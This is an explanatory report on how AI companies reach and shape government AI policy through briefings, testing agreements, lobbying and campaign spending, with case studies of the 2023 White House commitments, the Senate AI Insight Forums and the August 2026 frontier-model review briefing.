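# Which AI companies shape government AI policy, and who is left out of the briefings

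## How AI companies reach government, and what a briefing gives them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) help shape the government rules that apply to them. Since 2023, officials in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have had to decide which AI models need safety tests, who may see the results, and what developers must do before releasing a new system. The companies hold much of the information officials need for these decisions and publish only part of it, so officials ask them for it, often in a policy briefing. This is a meeting, usually closed, in which officials and invited companies exchange information about a planned rule or a new model. Companies can also reach government in other ways, but some can afford far more of these than others.

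### The companies and what they want

Meta and Microsoft are large platforms for which AI is one product among many, and they lobby on a wide range of issues. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's lobbyists worked on online child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The major companies favour one federal AI standard over separate state laws, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) describes the Trump administration as wanting the same.

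Frontier labs train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind is another, which makes Google both a platform and a lab. The labs care about copyright, data centres and government contracts, but a government decision can also stop them from selling their main product. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company's models became unavailable while it rushed to negotiate. Around the same time, the government delayed a new OpenAI model. The two labs ask for different rules. Anthropic presses Congress for safety requirements, while OpenAI's president and investors fund a campaign group that wants lighter regulation.

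Smaller developers train or adapt models without a frontier lab's money, staff or computing power. Some of them, such as Mistral in Paris and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer, so the developer can block a dangerous user or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded, so a rule that requires either power in effect bans releasing the weights. Not all smaller companies want less strict laws, however. Bria AI, an Israeli company, has endorsed a Senate bill that would let people sue AI companies for harm their systems cause.

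Domain-specific developers build models for a single field. TurbineOne builds them for defence. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, trains biological models, which learn mainly from data such as DNA or protein sequences. Developers like these have a stake in how a rule treats laboratory use or sequence data, which hardly matters to a company selling a chatbot.

Other industries also take part, including chipmakers such as Nvidia, venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, and copyright owners. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* reports that in earlier technology debates, companies of different sizes increasingly disagreed until the industry could no longer present a common position, and predicts that AI will speed up this split.

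### Training compute

A single number often decides which of these companies a rule reaches. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For the most common kind of language model, engineers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A rule that starts at 10²⁵ misses it, and a rule that starts at 10²⁴ catches it.

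Rule-writers like training compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, without a laboratory test. But it measures effort rather than danger. Better training methods reach the same ability with less compute, and a biological model may raise concerns about pathogens at a scale that would be trivial for a chatbot. Drafters must also decide what to count. Failed training runs, generating artificial data with another model, and later fine-tuning all use compute, and including them brings more companies under the rule.

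### Six ways in

A closed briefing costs a company little money, but the company needs someone who can explain a training run to an official and get to the capital at short notice, and officials who already know it well enough to invite it. The public mostly learns of these briefings from press releases and leaks. British ministers and senior European Commission officials publish lists of their meetings with outside interests, though the entries usually give little more than a subject line. No general US law requires officials to publish who attended a briefing or what anyone said.

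Under a testing agreement, a developer lets a government body examine its models, sometimes before release. In the United States that body is CAISI (later CAISSI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed its first agreements in August 2024. The company has to provide engineers' time and secure access, and may face delays, all of which a frontier lab can manage more easily than a start-up. The two sides normally announce the agreement but keep most of the results private.

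Written consultations are the most open channel. An agency publishes questions or a draft, anyone can reply for free, and the agency usually publishes the replies. Writing a reply takes time, and officials may not give all replies equal weight. There is a research literature on how they weigh them.

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia to its new AI Safety and Security Board. Governments normally publish who sits on such boards, and US law requires many of them to announce their meetings and open them to the public, with exceptions. Informal advisers face fewer requirements. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, advises President Trump. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* credits that role and the firm's lobbying with putting the firm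 at the centre of the administration's AI strategy.

Lobbying, which means paying people to press a case with officials, can be fairly cheap. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 the drone maker Lucid Bots paid its lobbying firm $30,000 and Character AI, which lets users design AI characters, paid $40,000. US lobbyists must file quarterly reports that list the client, the money, the issues and the agencies or chambers of Congress they contacted. The reports do not name the individual officials or give the arguments. Advice also goes unreported if the adviser never contacts an official on the client's behalf. TurbineOne works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on its AI messaging, but the firm is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees stay private.

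Campaign funding is by far the most expensive way for AI companies to reach government. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. They must report their donors and spending, but non-profit groups that work alongside them can often keep their donors secret.

### What companies spent on lobbying

Most published figures on AI lobbying are one of two kinds, which are easy to confuse. A company's quarterly total covers all its federal lobbying on every subject, including what it pays outside firms. Meta's total therefore includes child safety and privacy as well as AI. Bloomberg Government's industry-wide totals cover only fees paid to outside firms. Its analysts search those firms' filings for keywords, including "robotics", "big data" and "self-driving", and add up the fees. If a filing mentions both AI and taxes,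 they count the whole fee, because lobbyists do not have to itemise. Neither kind of figure isolates AI lobbying, and because the two overlap, adding them together counts some money twice. They can also differ widely. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft paid outside firms about $772,000 for AI-related work and spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying altogether.

Bloomberg Government counted almost $130 million in payments to lobbying firms for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Oprysko reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on a year earlier. That increase implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the supposed record later that year. The method of counting probably changed, so the apparent rise from $37 million to $53 million in a single quarter is not safe to quote as growth.

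More than 100 clients hired AI lobbyists for the first time in early 2026. They included universities, non-profits and advocacy groups as well as start-ups, and many had no particular bill in mind. Some wanted to sell AI tools to the government. Coretsu, a little-known start-up in that business, paid five firms $610,000 in the quarter, second only to Microsoft and ahead of Anthropic ($490,000) and OpenAI ($330,000). A small company can therefore buy a good deal of outside lobbying, but it usually lacks permanent staff. Fortune (2026) found that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists between them that quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

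The table gives each company's total lobbying spending on all subjects, in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from Axios (2025) and from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) supplies the figures for the first quarter of 2026 and the labs' figures for a year earlier. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from Axios and, for Anthropic's exact total, from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

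| Quarter | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 8.0 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Q3 2025 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Q1 2026 | 7.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Q2 2026 | 5.99 | 1.97 | 1.2 |

Anthropic's spending grew more than fivefold over this period and OpenAI's roughly doubled, but Meta spent three times as much as Anthropic in the last quarter shown. Meta also spent $5.8 million in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios (2025), and $6.5 million in the fourth. That brings its total for the year to about $26 million, compared with $3.1 million for Anthropic.

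*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Two other reports show that combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose that quarter, but they differ on the total. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the government watchdog POGO, gives about $7.5 million, up 23% on the previous quarter. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, gives nearly $6 million, with a record for each company. POGO seems to count more broadly in both quarters, since its growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while the totals in Stan's report add up to only $4.4 million.

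### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks led the AI industry's spending on the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in the company. It planned to spend $125 million on candidates who support lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Public First, which favours tighter rules, launched some months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

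*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records to calculate that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million was spent on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Spending slowed after Bores lost in June. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26 and still reported $34 million in cash, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the same analysis. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the groups backed lost.

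The public has only a partial view of this channel, despite its reporting rules. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Anthropic's gifts are also hard to classify. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, counts two donations of $20 million to Public First Action. Earle calls the group a super PAC and reports that it passed $3 million to a committee backing Bores. Sledge describes it as a non-profit and reports that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections.

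Meta has pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to its own, separate super PACs, according to Issue One (2025), a group that campaigns on money in politics. The advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026) puts technology companies' combined contributions to super PACs for the midterms at more than $190 million. That total is money paid in, much of which the committees may not have spent yet, so it is not directly comparable to the $50.7 million.

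### What changes hands in a briefing

A briefing seems to cost little compared with these sums, and it gives a company things that money does not buy directly, including time to prepare. If officials plan to require a new test before release, a lab that hears about it during the planning stage can hire people and move its launch date before a competitor reads about the requirement on publication day. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist whose firm represents Amazon and Waymo, told Oprysko that much of the work is companies making sure "they're not blindsided".

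An invited company can also argue over definitions while a rule is still being drafted. At that stage, officials can move a compute threshold or leave fine-tuning out of the compute count by editing a sentence. Once the rule is in force, the same change may require a lawsuit or an act of Congress.

A briefing can also tell a developer what an unpublished government test will measure, such as how well a model finds flaws in software. The developer can then run its own version first and fix the problems it finds. That may well make the model safer, but it may also produce a model that does well on that test and not much else. A developer that was not briefed takes the test without that preparation.

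Personal contacts may matter most when something goes wrong. In the quarter when the export controls affected Anthropic, its lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. A start-up with the same problem might first have to find out whom to call. Companies at the White House's August 2026 briefing on its reviews of frontier models could gain some of these advantages in a single meeting.

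Officials also learn from briefings what unreleased models can do, how long a test takes and whether a draft requirement is technically possible. If the scheme is voluntary, they get a sense of who will cooperate. They have few other sources for this information. Drawing on earlier legal scholarship, Dickinson (2026) writes in *Law Proofing the Future* that agencies lack the expertise and resources to regulate new technologies comprehensively, which is one reason they turn to experts in the regulated industry. A software trade group's lobbyist told Axios that demand in Congress for education about AI "has shot through the roof".

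Economists call this information asymmetry, where one side knows relevant facts that the other doesn't know and can't easily check. Suppose a lab tells an official that a proposed test would delay its next model by three months. The true figure might be three weeks, and the official has no easy way to find out. The lab can also mislead the official without lying, by choosing which true facts to present. Government testers reduce the problem, and so does a second company with different interests. If every company at the briefing sells a closed model, perhaps nobody will mention that a proposed duty is impossible for open-weight developers to meet.

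### Unequal access is not yet capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they regulate instead of the public. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A common explanation, which Dickinson takes from Mancur Olson, is that the few companies that benefit from a rule will fight for it, while the public won't fight over costs spread thinly across many people. Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should write fewer laws aimed at particular technologies, because the largest companies will shape those laws.

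That conclusion is open to doubt, because an industry can also keep a rule from being made. Leading the Future's opponents accuse it of buying freedom from regulation, while some members of Congress accuse Anthropic of using safety rules to freeze out competitors. The former diplomat James Andrew Lewis explained the logic of the second strategy to Earle: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

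Attendance lists and lobbying reports can show unequal access. Regulatory capture is harder to show because the evidence has to be in the content of the rule. A researcher would need to compare the draft from before the meeting, the company's request, and the final text. Even if the text moved towards the request, the company may have been right on a technical point, or officials may have intended the change anyway. The case for capture is stronger when the change helps the companies that attended, burdens other companies or the public, and has no good technical justification.

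A White House meeting on December 10, 2025 shows how hard it is to tell whether access changes policy. Technology executives and the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman met with President Trump and the commerce secretary, and Bloomberg Government reports that they successfully pressed for measures including more exports of AI chips. The next day, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The president's side had held this position since well before the meeting, as his allies in Congress had tried that summer to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, so the timing alone doesn't show that the meeting led to the order.

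Lobbying spending is also a poor proxy for influence. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and more than OpenAI in both quarters, but at least some of that money was probably a response to trouble with the government. In those six months, it fought the Pentagon over military uses of its models, the administration moved to label it a national security threat, and the Commerce Department imposed the export controls.

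## The 2023 voluntary commitments and the Senate's closed forums

In 2023, US officials first developed AI policy in meetings with selected companies. The White House negotiated voluntary safety commitments with 15 AI companies, and the Senate held nine closed discussions, the AI Insight Forums, with invited guests.

### How the White House got its commitments

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House (2023), the officials wanted to share their concerns about AI's risks, and President Biden dropped by to tell the executives that they must make sure their products are safe before release. The companies asked for and got a further meeting on cybersecurity. By June 9, the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, was talking about commitments "that we're working on right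 now" with the companies. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reports that the administration sought commitments partly because it feared regulation would come too slowly.

Seven companies signed on July 21: the four from the May meeting, plus Amazon, Meta and Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up. Eight more signed on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

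Officials also talked to people outside the companies. In its September announcement, the White House (2023) names 20 foreign governments it consulted on the commitments. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July, but by then officials and companies had been working on the text for at least three weeks, and it is unclear whether those leaders saw a draft.

### What the companies promised

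The signers made eight commitments. Before releasing new models, they would test them in-house and with outside experts for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They would share information about risks, and about attempts to bypass safeguards, with each other and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would mark AI-generated sound and images, for example with a watermark, and publish reports on what each model can and cannot do. The last two commitments, on research into social harms and on using AI against problems such as cancer, are much vaguer. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the text left open who would audit the companies.

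Some details suited the companies that signed first. The commitment to mark AI-generated content excludes text, the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the default voices of AI assistants, which Amazon and Google both sell. Both exceptions are weak evidence of regulatory capture because they have reasonable technical grounds. Rewording can remove a watermark from text, and few people mistake a voice assistant for a person. The security commitment covers only unreleased model weights, so Meta and Stability AI could sign it and still publish open-weight models.

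The later signers agreed to a different text. The White House's July version, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied the promises about particular models only to models more powerful than any already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company well behind the frontier could have signed it and taken on very few obligations, because its next model would not have been more powerful than GPT-4. The September version, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares new models with each company's own most advanced model. That was stricter for a smaller developer such as Cohere, whose next model would now count if it was more powerful than the company's last one.

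Other edits loosened the text. Officials added a sentence recognising that companies with different roles in AI development have different responsibilities. They narrowed the list of risks to test for, so that each applied only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". They also made testing and information sharing subject to privacy law and the companies' existing contracts. A business like Salesforce, which handles other companies' data under contract, might well have wanted these changes. It is unclear who asked for them, and the White House's own lawyers may have done so. The later signers may have won some adjustments, but the headings of the eight commitments stayed the same.

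In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well the 16 signers kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all of which had signed in July.

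The companies that helped write the text may have scored well because it described what they already did. They also have more staff to publish safety documents, which the scoring method rewards. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how would score zero on that commitment, as 11 of the 16 did. Wang and colleagues also point out that the commitment to protect weights makes little sense for signers that largely don't develop models. That problem began when officials offered much the same text to companies with quite different businesses.

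The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, which it said would require new laws. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also covered testing, the security of model weights and the labelling of AI content. Officials were already drafting that order when the first companies signed, so the overlap does not prove that the commitments shaped it. Congress did not write the commitments into law, but they outlasted the order because nobody formally withdrew them.

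### Nine forums behind closed doors

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced the forums in June 2023 and hosted them with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Schumer argued that ordinary hearings, which revolve around senators' questions, would not work for a subject this complicated. VentureBeat reported that the aim was to have experts "talking to one another" while senators listened.

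The first forum, on September 13, had 22 guests, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups, and Meredith Stiehm, president of the Writers Guild of America West, were also there. More than 65 senators attended.

Miller (2023) collected the attendance lists in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. The business figures in the table are the number of people on those lists from companies, investment firms, consultancies and law firms, excluding trade associations. The figure for the first forum comes from Miller's estimate that around 60% of the guests were from high-profile technology companies.

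| Date in 2023 | Subject | Participants | From businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 13 | General | 22 | about 13 |
| October 24 | Innovation | 21 | 8 |
| November 1 | Workforce | 15 | 4 |
| November 1 | High-impact uses, such as health and finance | 16 | 8 |
| November 8 | Elections | 18 | 5 |
| November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 | 3 |
| November 29 | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 7 |
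| December 6 | Extreme risks | 17 | 7 |
| December 6 | National security | 21 | 10 |

Unions had five of the 15 places at the workforce session but only one of 21 at the national security session, where two civil liberties groups were the only other counterweight to the technology and defence industries. Over the first six forums, Miller counts 44 participants from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities.

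Businesses made up their largest share of participants at the first forum, which also drew by far the most senators. They made up just over a third of participants at the other eight forums combined, but far fewer senators attended those. Apart from the hosts, only two senators attended any part of the session on extreme risks, and five attended any part of the one on national security. A senator who went to only one forum probably went to the first, which had the most executives.

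Smaller and open-weight developers also attended, mostly later. Cohere and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, attended the innovation forum. Stability AI and the Allen Institute for AI attended the one on transparency and copyright. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation, who attended the privacy forum, had expected attacks on open models as a security risk and was surprised that the discussion wasn't divisive. He blamed some of the big AI labs for such attacks, but no frontier lab was at that session, which may explain why it was calm.

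Absci, which uses AI to discover drugs, was the one developer of biological models that took part. Its chief executive, Sean McClain, spoke at the innovation forum. McClain (2023), in *Absci at the Senate AI Forum*, complained that the conversation about AI tends to focus on products like ChatGPT and pays less attention to health and biotechnology. Six weeks later, senators discussed biological weapons at the forum on extreme risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific had seats there, but no developer of biological models did. Senators therefore heard about the promise of these models from a company that builds them, but discussed the dangers without one present. The White House commitments had a similar gap. Google and Meta had trained models of proteins, but none of the 16 signers was mainly a biology company.

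### The argument about the format

Rounds defended closing the forums by saying that cameras encourage "grandstanding" and that lawmakers should feel comfortable asking about a subject they may not know well. The second reason is hard to accept because lawmakers could only submit questions in writing at the first forum, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*. Schumer told reporters that later forums could be open to the public (Axios, 2023), but the whole series was private.

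There is some evidence that senators learned quickly. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had expected the first forum to be a "nothingburger" and told reporters afterwards, "I learned a lot." Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, told Axios that the forum was speeding up the committee's work. These are senators' own impressions, and an open meeting might have taught them as much.

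Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, made the main case against the closed forums. *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (Washington Examiner, 2023) reports her argument that technology billionaires who want rules to protect their "near-monopolies" should lobby for them in public. She preferred a hearing, where witnesses may have to testify under oath and senators can press them. Josh Hawley, a Republican, thought the executives wanted to shape regulation to their own benefit and that the other guests were there to make the event look better. John Thune, also a Republican, found the format inefficient.

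Other critics of large companies disagreed. Bernie Sanders saw no harm in a dialogue, and Ted Cruz thought senators should hear from everybody and make up their own minds. Young challenged Warren and Hawley to name people missing from the list, which was fair but did not answer Warren's complaint about questions and secrecy. The forums also ran alongside open hearings, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified at one the day before the first forum.

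The senators chose the topics, so the companies did not literally set the agenda. The discussions give the critics more support. At the national security forum, Schumer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, the first few questions, which were about the need to develop military AI. Most of the technology companies present asked for more government funding, and the participants spent little time discussing whether that was wise.

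At the forum on extreme risks, Schumer asked everyone to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Participants also discussed whether companies were using such fears to win rules that would shut out competitors, and some told Miller that the group quickly dismissed the idea. The senators published attendance lists and written statements but no transcript, so outsiders cannot tell how good the counterarguments were.

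### The Senate roadmap

The four hosts published their conclusions on May 15, 2024, in the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*. They wanted Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence (Indiana University, *Federal Update*, 2024). *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) also lists money for the AI Safety Institute, a federal privacy law and a framework for deciding when to put export controls on powerful AI systems. Two proposals were particularly useful to smaller developers and researchers: a national programme to widen access to AI research resources, and a review of whether start-ups need new laws to help them compete. In most cases the senators only encouraged committees to consider legislation and left the committees to draft it.

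Business groups were pleased with the roadmap. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations in it and found that many matched positions the Chamber had long held. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, praised the roadmap too. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collects reactions from civil society, most of them hostile. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had taken part in the innovation forum, thought that even a skewed process could have produced something better. The law professor Spencer Overton found the word "bias" only three times in the roadmap, and two of those were in the appendix.

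The emphasis on funding matches what company representatives had asked for at the innovation forum, but academics also wanted research money. Schumer had also named the project the "SAFE Innovation Framework" in June 2023, before the first forum met, so the companies may have been pushing in a direction he had already chosen. The civil rights groups' experience is more telling, because they had seats at several forums and submitted detailed evidence on discrimination by AI systems, yet the roadmap contained little on the subject.

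In late November 2023, Schumer promised AI legislation within months, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a general AI law. The roadmap had supported action against sexual deepfakes, and a separate bill on them, the Take It Down Act, became law in May 2025. Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored it.

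## The White House briefing on frontier model reviews, August 2026

On August 4, 2026, White House officials briefed staff from a small group of technology companies on a new voluntary framework for how the government can examine the most capable AI models before their public release. Officials told the companies that they would not publish the text, so most developers know it only from leaks. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both attended, probably needed the briefing less than the others because they had already spent part of the summer negotiating with the government over particular models.

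### The reviews that came before the rules

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it could exploit flaws in software. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. The government's later scheme works in much the same way. It gives a small group early access to a powerful model so that they can repair their systems before attackers can use the same abilities.

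The government stepped in two months later, far more abruptly. On June 12 the Commerce Department's export control office gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive, and access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, stopped worldwide. *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over the framework, notes that officials had never used this legal power to control access to an AI model. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security. Mythos 5 came back first for organisations that federal agencies had chosen as "trusted partners". The department lifted all the controls on June 30, after 18 days.

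OpenAI went through its review without a public order. In late June it agreed, at the government's request, to limit its next models to partners that officials had vetted, and it released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. Google announced on July 21 that it too had given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

The sequence of events shows some of what Anthropic and OpenAI learned. Anthropic found out that the government could take a model off the market in an afternoon. OpenAI could watch this happen and then agree to limits, which seems to have harmed it less. Its public launch came about two weeks after the first reports of its restricted release, and it did not have to withdraw a model that customers were already using. Both companies also learned which officials made the decisions and what changes would satisfy them.

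The labs also saw how officials pick trusted partners. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises an index of documents the government has refused to release. The index lists 28 messages to AI labs, nearly all of them emails, naming the partners that could use a covered model early. The first dates from June 25, about five weeks before officials finished the framework. Officials drew the names from confidential customer lists, which presumably came from the labs. A lab that had handed over such a list in June knew what to prepare for its next model, while a competitor would have had to guess.

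The framework probably formalized the summer's evaluations. On the day of the briefing, Semafor reported that it was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials asked companies for models that were nearly ready to launch, which was roughly the situation in July. If the framework did follow the summer's evaluations, Anthropic and OpenAI had already tried out much of it and may have influenced it through the terms they accepted. An attendance list would not show this kind of access, though Anthropic gained it through a shutdown it did not choose.

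### The order of June 2, step by step

President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI security on May 21. The White House had already invited top AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump called off the signing because he feared the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

Accounts differ on how much the executive order changed between the May draft and the version the president signed on June 2. The Next Web reports that the draft would have required a 90-day review and given the government formal powers to evaluate models. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, finds only two notable differences between the versions. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary joined the list of officials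 to consult. Lennett also calls the two versions nearly identical. If BGR and Lennett are right, the review was always voluntary and the main change was its length.

Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR, so companies got most of the cut they wanted two months before the August briefing. That is some evidence of influence, but Trump's own worry about slowing the industry was also a reason for the cut. Adding the commerce secretary brought in the department that runs CAISI, with which OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed testing agreements.

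The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build the scheme. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security led the work. The Department of War acted through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

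The agencies' first task was a classified test of what the order calls "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not define the phrase, but finding and exploiting software flaws would be obvious examples. The agencies also had to set the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model and falls under the review. Developers can calculate a model's training compute in advance, but not its score on a secret test. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

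The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The developer of a covered model can then choose to give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also choose to help officials select the trusted partners, organisations that may use the model before the public can.

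The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports usually describe them as the period before public release. If a lab gives officials a finished model on September 1 and they use the full period, partners would get the model on October 1. The public would get it later, and the order doesn't limit how much later.

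Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading the scheme as a mandatory licence or permit for releasing models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, nonetheless told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". His description conflicts with the order's text but fits what happened in June. The order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the export control power that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. A lab has to consider those powers when deciding whether to decline a voluntary review.

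The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that officials leave out can't use it to demand a briefing or a place among the trusted partners.

### The meeting of August 4

Some companies had a chance to change the framework before the meeting. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the August 1 deadline. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) adds that industry sent back "red lines", meaning marked-up changes to the text. But people familiar with the plans told Semafor on the morning of the meeting that these three labs and Meta had not yet seen details of the framework. Both accounts could be true if the labs had seen a draft but not the final version.

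A White House official told Axios that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than the three labs, but was describing talks about next steps, after officials had finished the text. A company that joined then could learn the rules, but it had missed the stage when its comments might have changed them.

Press reports named six companies at the August 4 meeting: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. In Fortune that day, Forlini also listed "a variety of smaller companies" without naming them. A month later, however, Gold (2026) wrote in Semafor, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that smaller and open-source companies were "generally getting excluded from the administration's conversations". A source told Nolan, also of Fortune, that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework.

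These reports do not necessarily conflict. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* refers to more than one staff-level meeting, so a smaller company may have attended one that day and missed another. Gold is describing the administration's conversations in general, and "generally" allows exceptions. "Smaller" could also mean smaller than Microsoft, which would include start-ups worth billions of dollars. Forlini's phrase is therefore weak evidence that the developers with the least access to government attended. None of the six named companies works mainly in biology.

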